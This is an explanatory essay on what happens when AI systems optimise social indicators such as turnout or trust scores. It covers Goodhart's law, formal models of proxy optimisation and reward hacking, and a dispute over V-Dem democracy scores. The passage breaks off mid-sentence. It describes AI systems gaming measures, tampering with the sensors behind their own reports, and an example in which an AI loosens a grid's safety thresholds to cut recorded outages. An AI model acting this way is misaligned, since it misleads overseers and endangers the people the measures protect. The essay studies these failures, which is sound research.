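# What happens when AI systems optimise measures of a society's health

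## Social indicators, and how they could become targets for AI

Suppose a city council gives an AI system the electoral roll, a messaging budget and a single instruction to raise turnout at the next municipal election. Turnout rises by nine percentage points. Whether the city's democracy is healthier depends on how the system raised turnout, which the turnout figure doesn't show.

A social indicator is a number that people use to track a condition of society that nobody can observe directly. Examples include voter turnout, survey figures on trust in institutions, the scores that research institutes give to countries' democracies, and the share of automated decisions that a human reviews. An indicator becomes a *target* when someone attaches rewards, penalties or a training signal to it. *Proxy* is a broader term for any measurable quantity that stands in for a goal. People worried about what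 happens to proxies under pressure long before AI was a concern. AI changes the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and how widely a system searches for ways to raise the number.

### Where social indicators came from

The modern idea of social indicators came out of the American space programme. In 1962 NASA paid for a study of the long-range effects of space exploration on American life, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Space Exploration and Society*. The project's director, Raymond Bauer, and his colleagues found almost no suitable data and no settled method. They responded with a book, *Social Indicators* (1966), which Land and Michalos, two veterans of the field, treat as the founding document of the movement in the United States. Bauer defined indicators as statistics and other evidence that "enable us to assess where we stand and are going" in relation to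 our values and goals (quoted in Noll 2004, *Social Indicators and Quality of Life Research*).

The idea thrived for about a decade. The encyclopedia entry *Social Indicators* lists a research centre in Washington, a journal, repeated national surveys such as the General Social Survey, and a prototype national social report that the Johnson administration published on its last day in office, in 1969. Funding cuts closed the centre in the 1980s, partly because policymakers doubted the indicators had been much use to them.

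Two views of what social indicators were for coexisted. In one, as Noll describes it, statisticians follow social change and inform the public, and policy benefits indirectly. This is diagnostic use, which means finding out how things stand without rewarding anyone for the level of the indicator. The other view ties indicators to policy goals. Mancur Olson, the economist who was the main author of the 1969 report, wanted a social indicator to be a direct measure of welfare, so that if it moved in the right direction "while other things remain equal", people were better off. Assuming that other things remain equal is reasonable until somebody has a stake in the indicator, when the easiest way to raise it may be to neglect those other things. The encyclopedia entry gives three conditions for treating an indicator as a policy goal, none of which concerns what people will do to the number once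 it is a goal: society must agree on what needs improving, "better" must have a clear meaning, and it must make sense to add the figures up at the level where policy operates.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, encountered this problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply, hoping to control inflation. Each country picked the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting the money in an economy) that had shown the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975, many of these relations had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart acknowledged that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed the figures anyway, but he found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates that the central banks had chosen.

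At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a joke, based on limited observation and no theory. The mechanism, according to an explanation cited by McIntyre (2000), is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets, so when a central bank restricts one kind of money, banks can supply another that the statistic leaves out. Goodhart later added a second mechanism, which is less often quoted. Authorities that have set a target want to show that they met it, and may ignore it when they see those they regulate manipulating the result.

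Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, stated two "pessimistic laws" in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976). The first is that people come under more pressure to corrupt a quantitative social indicator the more they use it for decisions. The second is that heavier use also makes the indicator more likely to damage the social processes it exists to monitor. He had put forward versions of this idea since 1969. In one of his examples, people distrusted Chicago's vote count despite elaborate precautions, but trusted its census, which had few. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had real consequences for jobs, money and power, while until shortly before then nobody had used the census for political decisions. He described his evidence as mostly anecdotal and claimed the laws only for the United States, although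 he also cited Soviet factories.

Goodhart and Campbell described different losses. In Goodhart's case, the central bank can no longer judge the state of the economy from its chosen aggregate, though the economy itself may be unharmed. In Campbell's second law, the thing being measured is damaged as well. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught them the answers to items on the final test. The scores no longer showed what the pupils knew, and the pupils had spent lesson time on those answers instead of on learning the subject.

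Most people now quote a third version, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in 1997 about the auditing of British universities, following an essay by Keith Hoskin: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It covers any measure, and it drops both Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's second law. Taken literally, it is probably too strong, since Campbell himself pointed to the census and the American cost-of-living index as figures that seemed fairly resistant to distortion even though people used them. A more careful term for what Goodhart saw is decoupling, the weakening or loss of the relation between an indicator and what it measured. In a *Goodhart failure*, the proxy keeps improving under pressure while the goal stops improving or gets worse. Later theorists have split the law into several variants with different causes.

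### Gradual disempowerment, and the numbers meant to detect it

AI is also a reason to want new indicators, because some of the harms people fear from it would be hard to see. The leading example is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces them, without any AI system having to seize power or disobey anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy, culture and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and they cannot run without human labour and thought. Both reasons weaken as AI takes over the work. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive and reasonably cooperative, but it would lose that need if it could live on taxes from AI profits. The loss of influence also spreads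 from one area to another, since firms that grow rich on automation can lobby for rules that favour more of it.

This is a measurement problem because the familiar indicators could look excellent throughout. Kulveit and colleagues imagine GDP growing fast, crime falling and elections continuing on schedule while voters have less and less influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also separates formal authority from effective influence, and allows that the authority could outlast the influence. These arguments are about the future. The most obvious warning sign would be a fall in labour's share of American GDP, but on the figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, that share had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century.

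To respond to such a drift people would first have to "detect and quantify" it, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest metrics for each of the three systems:

- Economic: labour's share of GDP, with AI's share as a separate category; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make; the scale of AI spending without supervision; and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries.
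- Cultural: the proportion of widely consumed content that humans rather than AI systems mainly create; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; and changes in the way culture is passed on. They would add tests of how well leading models can move people emotionally, write persuasively or create ideologies, and closer monitoring of the influence that deployed systems have on their users.
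- Political: the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it; the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and the security services; and how far traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

They offer all of these for detection, and their scheme doesn't tie money, promotion or training rewards to the level of a metric. But they also discuss laws that would require human oversight of critical decisions. They expect that the more value such a law sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it will be, and that companies may hand authority to AI "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". A regulator would need a figure to enforce, and if it chose the fraction of decisions that AI makes, which is an obvious candidate, it would be attaching penalties to a metric proposed for detection.

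An earlier difficulty is knowing what the metrics measure. Kulveit and colleagues concede that for many of these systems they lack an external reference point for how well the system serves people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even within the military. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, examines what it calls situational disempowerment and treats Kulveit and colleagues' version as more permanent, structural and pervasive. Without an agreed definition, it would be hard to tell whether one of these metrics had decoupled, since there would be little to compare it with.

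### Getting what we can measure

*What failure looks like*, a March 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives a reason to expect AI in particular to strain indicators. Christiano worries that machine learning will make people much better at getting "what we can measure", and that a slow-rolling catastrophe could follow. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, and machine learning is very good at this kind of search. It is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because that produces no quick result to learn from. The same gap exists between reducing reported crime and reducing crime, and between raising reported life satisfaction and improving lives.

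One objection is that people usually notice when optimisation goes wrong. The mathematician George Dantzig once had an early computer work out his ideal diet. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar, and after a few more rounds Dantzig gave up and ate sensibly. That error was easy to catch because the computer only made a recommendation, and the recommendation was absurd. In a reply to readers, Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) described a harder case, in which developers train AI to act so that people would approve of videos of the results. When things had gone badly wrong, the videos would still look fine, and the facts that revealed the problem would be too complicated for people to follow. Carl Shulman, in the same discussion, doubted that such a state could last. He thought that people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to reverse things like click-maximising manipulation, and that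 if they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose control altogether. Christiano's own median forecast was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The disagreement is largely about whether anyone keeps a way of checking how things are going that doesn't depend on the measure the AI is optimising.

### Four routes from indicator to target

The most direct way to make an indicator a target is to train an AI system on it. A developer uses the indicator, or a model that predicts it, as the score for adjusting the system's internal parameters. For example, a social media company might train its feed to improve users' answers to a survey question about trust. A social-science measure used this way is a *societal objective function*. Training improves the score through a very large number of small adjustments, none of which requires the system to represent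 the survey's purpose.

The council in the opening example instead stated a goal in words to an agent, an AI system that plans and acts through software tools. The agent searches for ways to meet the goal while it works, within its budget and permissions. An agent that understands language can in principle consider what the council must have meant, which a ranking formula cannot do, but it may not.

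AI can also add pressure to an indicator that it has no access to. A police chief whose standing depends on the share of crimes solved, or a firm whose contract depends on a satisfaction score, can use AI to predict cases, sort them and draft the paperwork. The incentive still lies with the chief or the firm, as in the situation Campbell originally described, but AI does the work much faster and more cheaply than human staff.

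The last route is through compliance figures, which differ a little because they tend to have a threshold. If a law requires a human to review 95 per cent of an agency's automated refusals, the agency gains nothing by going above 95 per cent and benefits from spending as little as it can to get there, perhaps by using a reviewer who approves a case every few seconds.

In practice, the routes would probably combine. For example, a ministry could rank cities by voter turnout, one city could buy an AI agent to improve its rank, and the vendor could then train the next version of the agent on whichever campaigns raised turnout most.

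### Gaming and falsification

People under pressure to improve an indicator can *falsify* it, by reporting an untrue number, or *game* it, by taking real actions that raise the number without serving the indicator's purpose. Campbell gives examples of both. Police departments under pressure over their clearance rates, the proportion of crimes solved, falsified them by failing to record complaints or by recording them only after solving the crime. Soviet factories gamed their production targets. Those with a target for weight made their heaviest items, such as the largest nails, and those with a target for the number of items made the smallest. The factories could report their output truthfully, but nobody needed much of what they made.

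Some cases involve both a real change in behaviour and a false record. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whom Campbell cites, found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more of the unsolved burglaries on the police's books. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false, in which case some burglaries would have been wrongly recorded as solved.

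An auditor who compares records with events can catch falsification but will pass a gamed figure, because every entry in it is correct. Detecting gaming requires separate evidence about the goal. If the city's nine extra points came from ballots cast in the names of people who stayed at home, an audit of the ballots would expose the forgery. It would find nothing wrong if the points came from frightening messages sent to the residents most likely to vote out of fear.

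An AI system with control over its own reporting could in principle either game a measure or tamper with the sensors behind it. Shulman quoted Christiano's older argument that it is much easier to control what reaches the sensors than to make the world good. Christiano replied that most ways of corrupting sensors pass through stages with visible hints, which a weaker AI could recognise and penalise, so he expected this kind of failure to come late. If he is right, gaming is the more pressing problem for now, since it need not involve any tampering that a monitor could spot.

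Several very different kinds of evidence bear on how often this happens, and how badly. Researchers have used formal models to work out when raising a proxy stops helping, and measurement studies to check whether the indicators were sound before anyone tried to raise them. Governments have long records of their own targets, in public services and in China's scoring of its officials. Other evidence comes from field experiments on turnout, surveys of trust, counts of human review, and feeds that companies and researchers have ranked for social goals. The most direct evidence about AI comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers train systems on votes, persuasion or welfare scores and observe what they learn to do.

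## Formal models: when raising a proxy stops serving the goal

Formal models can show what has to be true for an indicator to fail, though not how often indicators fail in practice. Several of them contradict Strathern's sweeping version of Goodhart's law. In some models a proxy keeps serving its goal however hard it is optimised, while in others it stops helping or does harm. Which of these happens usually depends on a few assumptions that one can compare with a real society.

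### Four ways for a proxy and its goal to part

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. The *regressional* variant affects every inexact indicator. If a proxy is the goal plus some error, picking the highest score partly means picking a high error. Suppose a state studies its ten highest-turnout cities to learn what healthy local democracy looks like. Some of them will be on the list because they had an unusually close mayoral race that year, so on average the ten will be less healthy than their turnout suggests.

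The *extremal* variant arises because people learn what an indicator means from ordinary cases, while hard optimisation produces unusual ones. Among towns where 30 to 60 per cent of residents vote, higher turnout may well go with a more engaged public, but turnout of 99 per cent is more likely to be a sign of compulsion. Sometimes the indicator fails in extreme cases because people fitted too simple a relationship to too little data. At other times the relationship itself changes past some point, as when a wind gauge starts to read too low in winds beyond its design limit.

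Both of these can happen when somebody only selects among existing cases, but the *causal* variant requires an intervention. Residents who care about local affairs tend to vote and to attend public meetings, so turnout is a reasonable guide to how many people care. If the city begins to fine non-voters, turnout will rise, but the number who care may not change.

In the *adversarial* variant, a second party has aims of its own. If the state pays towns according to the percentage of registered voters who vote, a town clerk can raise that percentage by striking inactive voters off the roll. The state could not have predicted this from its earlier data, because nobody had previously had a reason to tamper with the roll. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A second party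 can also exploit an indicator when no payment depends on it. A software vendor that knows the state copies its high-turnout cities could sell to those cities first, and the state would then spread the vendor's product even if it did nothing for turnout.

The distinctions matter because the variants need different remedies. More data would help with a badly fitted relationship, but it wouldn't stop the clerk.

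### The simplest model

In a simple model, M = G + E, where M is the indicator, G is the goal and E is the error. G and E are independent and normally distributed (following a bell curve), each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Because they contribute equally to the spread of M, the best estimate of G for a given M is M/2.

Suppose a city chooses a civic programme by its score on M alone. With 100 programmes to choose from, the winner has an M of about 3.5 and a G of about 1.8. With 10,000, the winner has an M of about 5.4 and a G of about 2.7. The gap between M and G grows from 1.8 to 2.7, so a city that took the score at face value would be more disappointed when it had more programmes to choose from, but it would still get a better programme. This is regressional Goodhart on its own, and it is mostly a reason to discount high scores.

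Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, analyse the case where the goal and the error are both normally distributed and correlated. If G has variance a, E has variance b and their covariance is c, then under hard selection G grows by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) for each unit of M. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives the M/2 above. The numerator is the covariance between the indicator and the goal, so under these normal distributions, if the two are positively correlated to begin with, pushing the indicator further always raises the goal on average.

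They also show that, among the top-scoring options, the correlation between M and G shrinks towards zero as the cut-off rises. The indicator becomes less useful for telling good programmes from the very best, but choosing by it still helps, so this decoupling is not a Goodhart failure. They call it *benign* Goodhart.

### Heavy tails

All of this depends on very large errors being extremely rare. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than any exponential curve. For a civic programme, an extreme error might be a loophole that greatly increases measured turnout without improving democratic health.

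Suppose the error still has a variance of 1 but now follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail. The highest-scoring of 100 programmes then has an average G of about 1.25. The highest-scoring of 10,000 typically has an M of around 15, but an average G of only about 0.3. Choosing from more programmes makes the outcome worse because a list of 10,000 nearly always includes one with a huge error, which gives it the highest score.

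Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They assume that the error is independent of the goal and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than usual), and that the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter. The expected goal then falls back to its average over all the options as selection gets stricter. If the error is independent but its tail is lighter than any exponential, and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal instead rises without limit. The word "catastrophic" is a little misleading, because the city in the first case does no worse on average than if it had chosen at random, though it wastes its effort and misses the gains from a more modest search.

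Kwa and colleagues focused mainly on language models trained on human ratings. Developers usually penalise these models for drifting far from their original behaviour, hoping to limit the damage from errors in the ratings. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty doesn't guarantee this, because a model can occasionally take a hugely overrated action, which greatly raises its average score but barely changes its overall behaviour. The two open-source scoring models the researchers tested appeared to have light tails, although the researchers could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

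*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a goal that lies between 0 and 1 and an indicator whose error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. As selection on the indicator becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal rises, then drops sharply, and ends up where it would have been with no selection. Among the top candidates, higher scores go with lower values of the goal. The paper gives a rough rule for thick-tailed errors. If the indicator and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.99, the paper's approximate formula allows selecting about one option in 50 billion before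 the indicator loses most of its power to discriminate.

The tail of the goal matters as well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that a high score becomes an excellent guide if a few programmes really are far better than the rest and large errors are rarer than large successes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises this line of work as showing that optimisation is useful while the goal has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows relative to the goal's.

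Even when no tail is heavy, raising an indicator can stop improving the goal if the error depends on the goal. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is normally distributed with variance 1. Programmes with a true value between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with variance 4, and the indicator scores all other programmes exactly. The errors average zero at every level of the goal, and all the tails are light. But extremely high scores come almost entirely from programmes in the middle range, so choosing programmes with ever higher scores eventually stops raising the goal.

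The worst results come from combining this dependence with heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected goal falls without limit because the error's tail is thickest where the goal is lowest, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal. For example, if the methods that can inflate turnout the most are also the most damaging, such as intimidation, then selecting for high turnout favours those methods. Majka and El-Mhamdi find a similar decline when large errors go with low values of the goal. The goal falls to its minimum and, surprisingly, falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

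### Effort moves to what is measured

Economists often start from a problem in which a *principal*, such as an employer or a government, pays an *agent* to do several things but can measure only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate it with a dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers can drill basic skills, which the tests measure, or encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss. In the main version of the model, the agent cares how much total effort the work takes, but not how that effort is divided between tasks, and will do some work without a bonus. Any bonus for test scores then makes an hour of drilling worth more to teachers than an hour of anything else, so they shift their effort away from the unmeasured task.

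The best contract can therefore be a fixed wage, even when a good measure of one task exists and agents respond strongly to pay. The harder it is to measure the other tasks that compete for an agent's attention, the weaker the incentive should be on the task that is easy to measure. This result does not require anyone to cheat, and in the model the scores are accurate and pupils do get better at basic skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a related model by the economist George Baker, in which an imperfect measure leads agents to work hard in the wrong circumstances. This is another reason for weaker incentives than the standard theory recommends.

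Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI. They suppose that a task has many dimensions of quality, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the system has limited effort. A fraction λ of its behaviour follows the evaluation, and the rest follows what the designer wants. If two dimensions are equally valuable but only one is scored, and returns grow as the square root of effort, an ideal system would divide its effort evenly. At λ = 0.5 the system in the model puts 80 per cent into the scored dimension, which lowers the work's value by about 5 per cent compared with an even split. At λ = 0.9 it puts in 99 per cent, and the loss is about 23 per cent.

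Wang and Huang present the distortion as inevitable, and under their assumptions it is. But they compare the system with an ideal allocation of its effort, and work that falls short of the ideal can still be well worth having, so the theorem alone doesn't establish a Goodhart failure. They also prove that evaluation covers a shrinking share of what matters as an AI agent gains tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs that might interact badly and a hundred make 4,950, while Wang and Huang expect spending on evaluation to grow more slowly than the number of pairs. The proof assumes that a constant fraction of the pairs matters and that each of those needs its own check. The result seems less worrying if one test of the whole job can catch many bad interactions at once.

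### Objectives that leave things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens if an AI system optimises an incomplete objective indefinitely. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them. A constraint limits how high all the attributes can be at once.

One example is a system that ranks content for users, where the designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the system pursues only revenue and engagement quality, at the expense of diversity and well-being. The total rises at first, and could reach 20 with all four at 5. But the system continues past that point because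 revenue and engagement quality can still increase. If no attribute can go below zero, those two end at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of about 14. The designer ends up worse off than at the start, even though the early results would have looked good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising *any* fixed incomplete objective eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off. The attributes must compete under a common limit, and pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or bad, usually because of diminishing returns. At least one attribute left out of the objective must also be able to fall very low. If the omitted attributes cannot fall below a certain level, as in the example above, the loss is limited.

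Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a more pessimistic result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which studies systems that pursue a fixed objective about outcomes. In one of their examples, an AI system maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored partly on how few outages occur. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer could patch that loophole, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many loopholes to list in advance.

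Their theorem puts a lower bound on how much information about the designer's wishes a safe objective must contain. The bound is high when acceptable outcomes are rare, and when nobody knows beforehand which outcomes will be attainable, because the objective must then rank a vast number of fallback outcomes correctly. If the objective contains less information than the bound requires, a sufficiently capable system falls below a safety threshold that random behaviour could meet. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is hard to accept for a society, because people who object to one rigged election will object to most others. Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by grouping outcomes into classes of equal value, but the classes must still be independent.

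### Proxies that nobody can hack

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) look for a stronger guarantee. They call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of behaviour can raise the proxy while lowering the goal. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Counting the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable, as long as the robot simply picks a set of rooms.

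This guarantee fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic and bedroom on 60 per cent of days and does nothing on the rest averages 1.2 on the proxy, while one that cleans the attic and kitchen every day averages only 1. The owner would much prefer the second robot, because it cleans two rooms a day instead of an average of 1.2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, when every random mixture of behaviours is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the goal does or gives them all the same score. This holds even if the system is restricted to behaviours that already do nearly as well as possible. If the system can choose only from a finite list of behaviours, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the goal, but it may not be the one the designer has in mind.

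The theorem covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend on the current state and action. It counts a proxy as hackable if the proxy ranks any two behaviours in the opposite order to the true reward, even if the difference is tiny or no system would ever find them. Skalse and colleagues call this definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical test, under which hacking occurs when optimising a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under some baseline behaviour. For a social indicator, the natural baseline is how things stood before anyone made it a target.

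### Does a society fit the assumptions?

The multitask and omitted-attribute results depend on goods competing for scarce resources. Some civic goods compete because officials have limited hours and residents limited attention, while others support each other. In economists' terms, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains, two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. If people who start voting also start following the council's business, turnout and public knowledge are complements, and a campaign for turnout would also increase public knowledge somewhat, at least until the easy gains ran out. Societies can also set minimum standards for some attributes. For example, a court that reliably protects the secret ballot prevents anyone from sacrificing it to raise turnout.

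**Adaptation.** Most of these models hold the environment fixed, but people change in response to attempts to influence them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The designer's measure is correct except that it underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 possible settings of the algorithm, the measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. The best setting achieves a satisfaction score of 56,539, but the setting that scores highest on the measure achieves only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat this result only as suggestive because the model is very simple. Adaptation could also help, because residents who dislike a turnout campaign can complain or vote the council out. The models leave out such corrections, except for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version in which a person revises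 the objective.

Turnout can't go above 100 per cent, and a trust survey has a highest possible answer. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the failure they describe, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the error, which is the difference between the indicator and the goal, can have a long tail even when the indicator has none. In a city with 90 per cent turnout, democracy might be slightly weaker than the figure suggests, or it might be ruined. Capping a score can also create errors. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading system with capped rewards has no incentive to take huge losses into account. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are in real metrics. Without it, it's difficult to say which of these theorems applies to a given social indicator.

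### When optimising a proxy is harmless

Optimising a proxy is safe if the proxy ranks the options exactly as the goal does, but few social indicators could meet that standard. It is also safe, on average, if the proxy and the goal are jointly normal and positively correlated, or if the proxy's errors are independent of the goal and have very light tails. In these cases people should expect the goal to improve less than the score suggests, but they have no reason to stop raising the proxy.

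Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every gain on an incomplete objective is a real gain if the system holds all the omitted attributes constant and the objective values the remaining ones correctly. This is difficult because there are many omitted attributes and nobody has listed them. They also prove that a person can keep making progress by revising the objective, provided that the revisions are frequent relative to how fast the system changes the world, and that the system puts any resources it frees by destroying things towards its objective. If the system can destroy things without using the freed resources this way, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

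The amount of optimisation pressure matters too. A council choosing among five programmes that its staff have already examined is unlikely to come across a bizarre loophole. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' law, which states that for any limit on how much information an objective can contain, some objective within that limit does better than no optimisation, provided it is optimised with suitable restraint. They don't show how to find the right amount of pressure for an existing objective. In the heavy-tailed example above, the score keeps climbing as the goal falls, so nobody can tell from the score alone when to stop.

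A good correlation in past data is enough to show that raising a proxy will serve the goal only in special cases, such as when the two are jointly normal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends testing a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide, and adds that stronger optimisation doesn't always reduce performance on the real target. Testing turnout this way would mean running a campaign at close to its intended strength in a few places and using separate evidence to find out what else changed there.

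## Measurement studies: whether democratic health can be measured well enough to optimise

A council would need a separate measure of democratic health to know whether higher turnout had improved its democracy. Nobody publishes a well-tested one for towns, but several exist for countries. The most detailed comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project headquartered at the University of Gothenburg, which scores about 180 countries every year.

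Whether a score like this is good enough depends on its use. Ranking countries roughly is fairly easy, but detecting a change from one year to the next is much harder. Someone who wants to optimise the score also needs it to stay accurate while people are trying to raise it.

### How V-Dem builds a score

V-Dem's staff look up some facts themselves, such as the share of adults with a legal right to vote, but most of the questions call for judgement. A question about election violence between civilians, for example, has five possible answers, from widespread violence with many deaths or refugees (0) to a peaceful election (4). *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) explains that the project puts such questions to experts, most of them academics. The project tries to find at least five experts for each question in each country, and wants at least three of the five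 to be nationals or permanent residents.

Experts use these scales differently, so one may answer "somewhat" where another would answer "not really". V-Dem therefore borrows a type of statistical model from educational testing. The model treats each answer as an imperfect reading of an underlying level of violence, and uses patterns of agreement to estimate how reliable each expert is and where each draws the line between categories. To make countries comparable, several hundred experts rate more than one country. Many also rate *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of invented cases. If two experts rate the same invented case differently, they are probably using the scale differently.

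V-Dem then combines the answers into indices. Its Electoral Democracy Index has five components, each between 0 and 1: elected officials (O), suffrage (S), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A) and freedom of expression (E). The index is the average of a weighted sum and a product:

Index = ½ (O/8 + S/8 + C/4 + A/4 + E/4) + ½ (O × S × C × A × E)

In the sum, strength in one component can make up for weakness in another, whereas one very low component makes the whole product low. Coppedge and colleagues see merit in the product because universal suffrage is worth little if elections are fraudulent. They also see merit in the sum, because a country with restricted suffrage is less undemocratic if people without a vote can still strike and protest, as they could in Switzerland before 1971 but not in Mussolini's Italy. Having no strong reason to prefer either, V-Dem weights them equally.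 V-Dem's separate Liberal Democracy Index combines this one with a measure of civil liberties and of how far courts and legislatures constrain the executive.

V-Dem repeats the calculation hundreds of times with different plausible values for the expert ratings and reports an interval that contains 68 per cent of the results. For the United States in 2025, V-Dem put the Liberal Democracy Index at 0.57, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.62.

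### The dispute over backsliding

In the decade to 2021, V-Dem's average score for the world's countries fell slightly. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, asked whether democracy had declined or the experts scoring it had become more pessimistic. They gathered indicators that need little judgement and found little sign of a global decline. Ruling parties had lost elections at a roughly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' average vote share in presidential elections had gradually fallen. An index of whether voters had a choice of legal parties rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s and stayed there. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their last permitted term 234 times. They made a serious attempt to stay on in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. The evidence on the press was mixed, because the number of journalists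 in jail had been rising since about 2000 but the number murdered had been falling since about 2008.

Little and Meng think that a change in the experts' standards explains at least part of the difference. News coverage of democratic backsliding had grown a great deal, so experts may have heard about more violations than before, or judged the same ones more harshly. V-Dem's model adjusts for harsh and lenient experts but assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. Another possible explanation is that leaders had switched to subtler methods, which experts notice and simple indicators miss. Little and Meng doubt this, because leaders who had become better at subtle manipulation should have been winning more elections. But they concede that incumbents may also have been governing worse, so that manipulation only made up for lost support.

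V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) replied in the same journal with *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They compared an index that Little and Meng built from their indicators with V-Dem's electoral index. The correlation was 0.56 among cases that scored below 0.4 on V-Dem's index, and only 0.16 among the more democratic ones. By V-Dem's figures, 32 countries clearly declined between 2012 and 2022, and 11 clearly improved. Knutsen and colleagues tested whether general pessimism had biased the experts' ratings, which they call "bad-vibes bias", and found no evidence of it. They also think it unlikely, because experts rate specific things like election violence, and the pessimism would have to affect most of them across many separate questions. But they acknowledge that if all the experts on a country became stricter at the same time,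 V-Dem's model probably couldn't correct for it.

Little and Meng had warned that their index only summarised global trends and was unsuitable for scoring individual countries, so the low correlation is less damaging to them than it looks. It still means that their index could not replace V-Dem's.

In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used observable facts to predict existing indices' scores. They found some backsliding, but it began later and was weaker than some of the original indices suggested, with at most a modest decline in the average level of democracy. Two of the four researchers had also signed the V-Dem reply. In their own response, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng pointed out that no one disputed that some countries were becoming less democratic.

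V-Dem's latest annual report is much more alarming. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, count 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic and 18 that are becoming more democratic. How bad the global picture looks depends heavily on how they average the countries:

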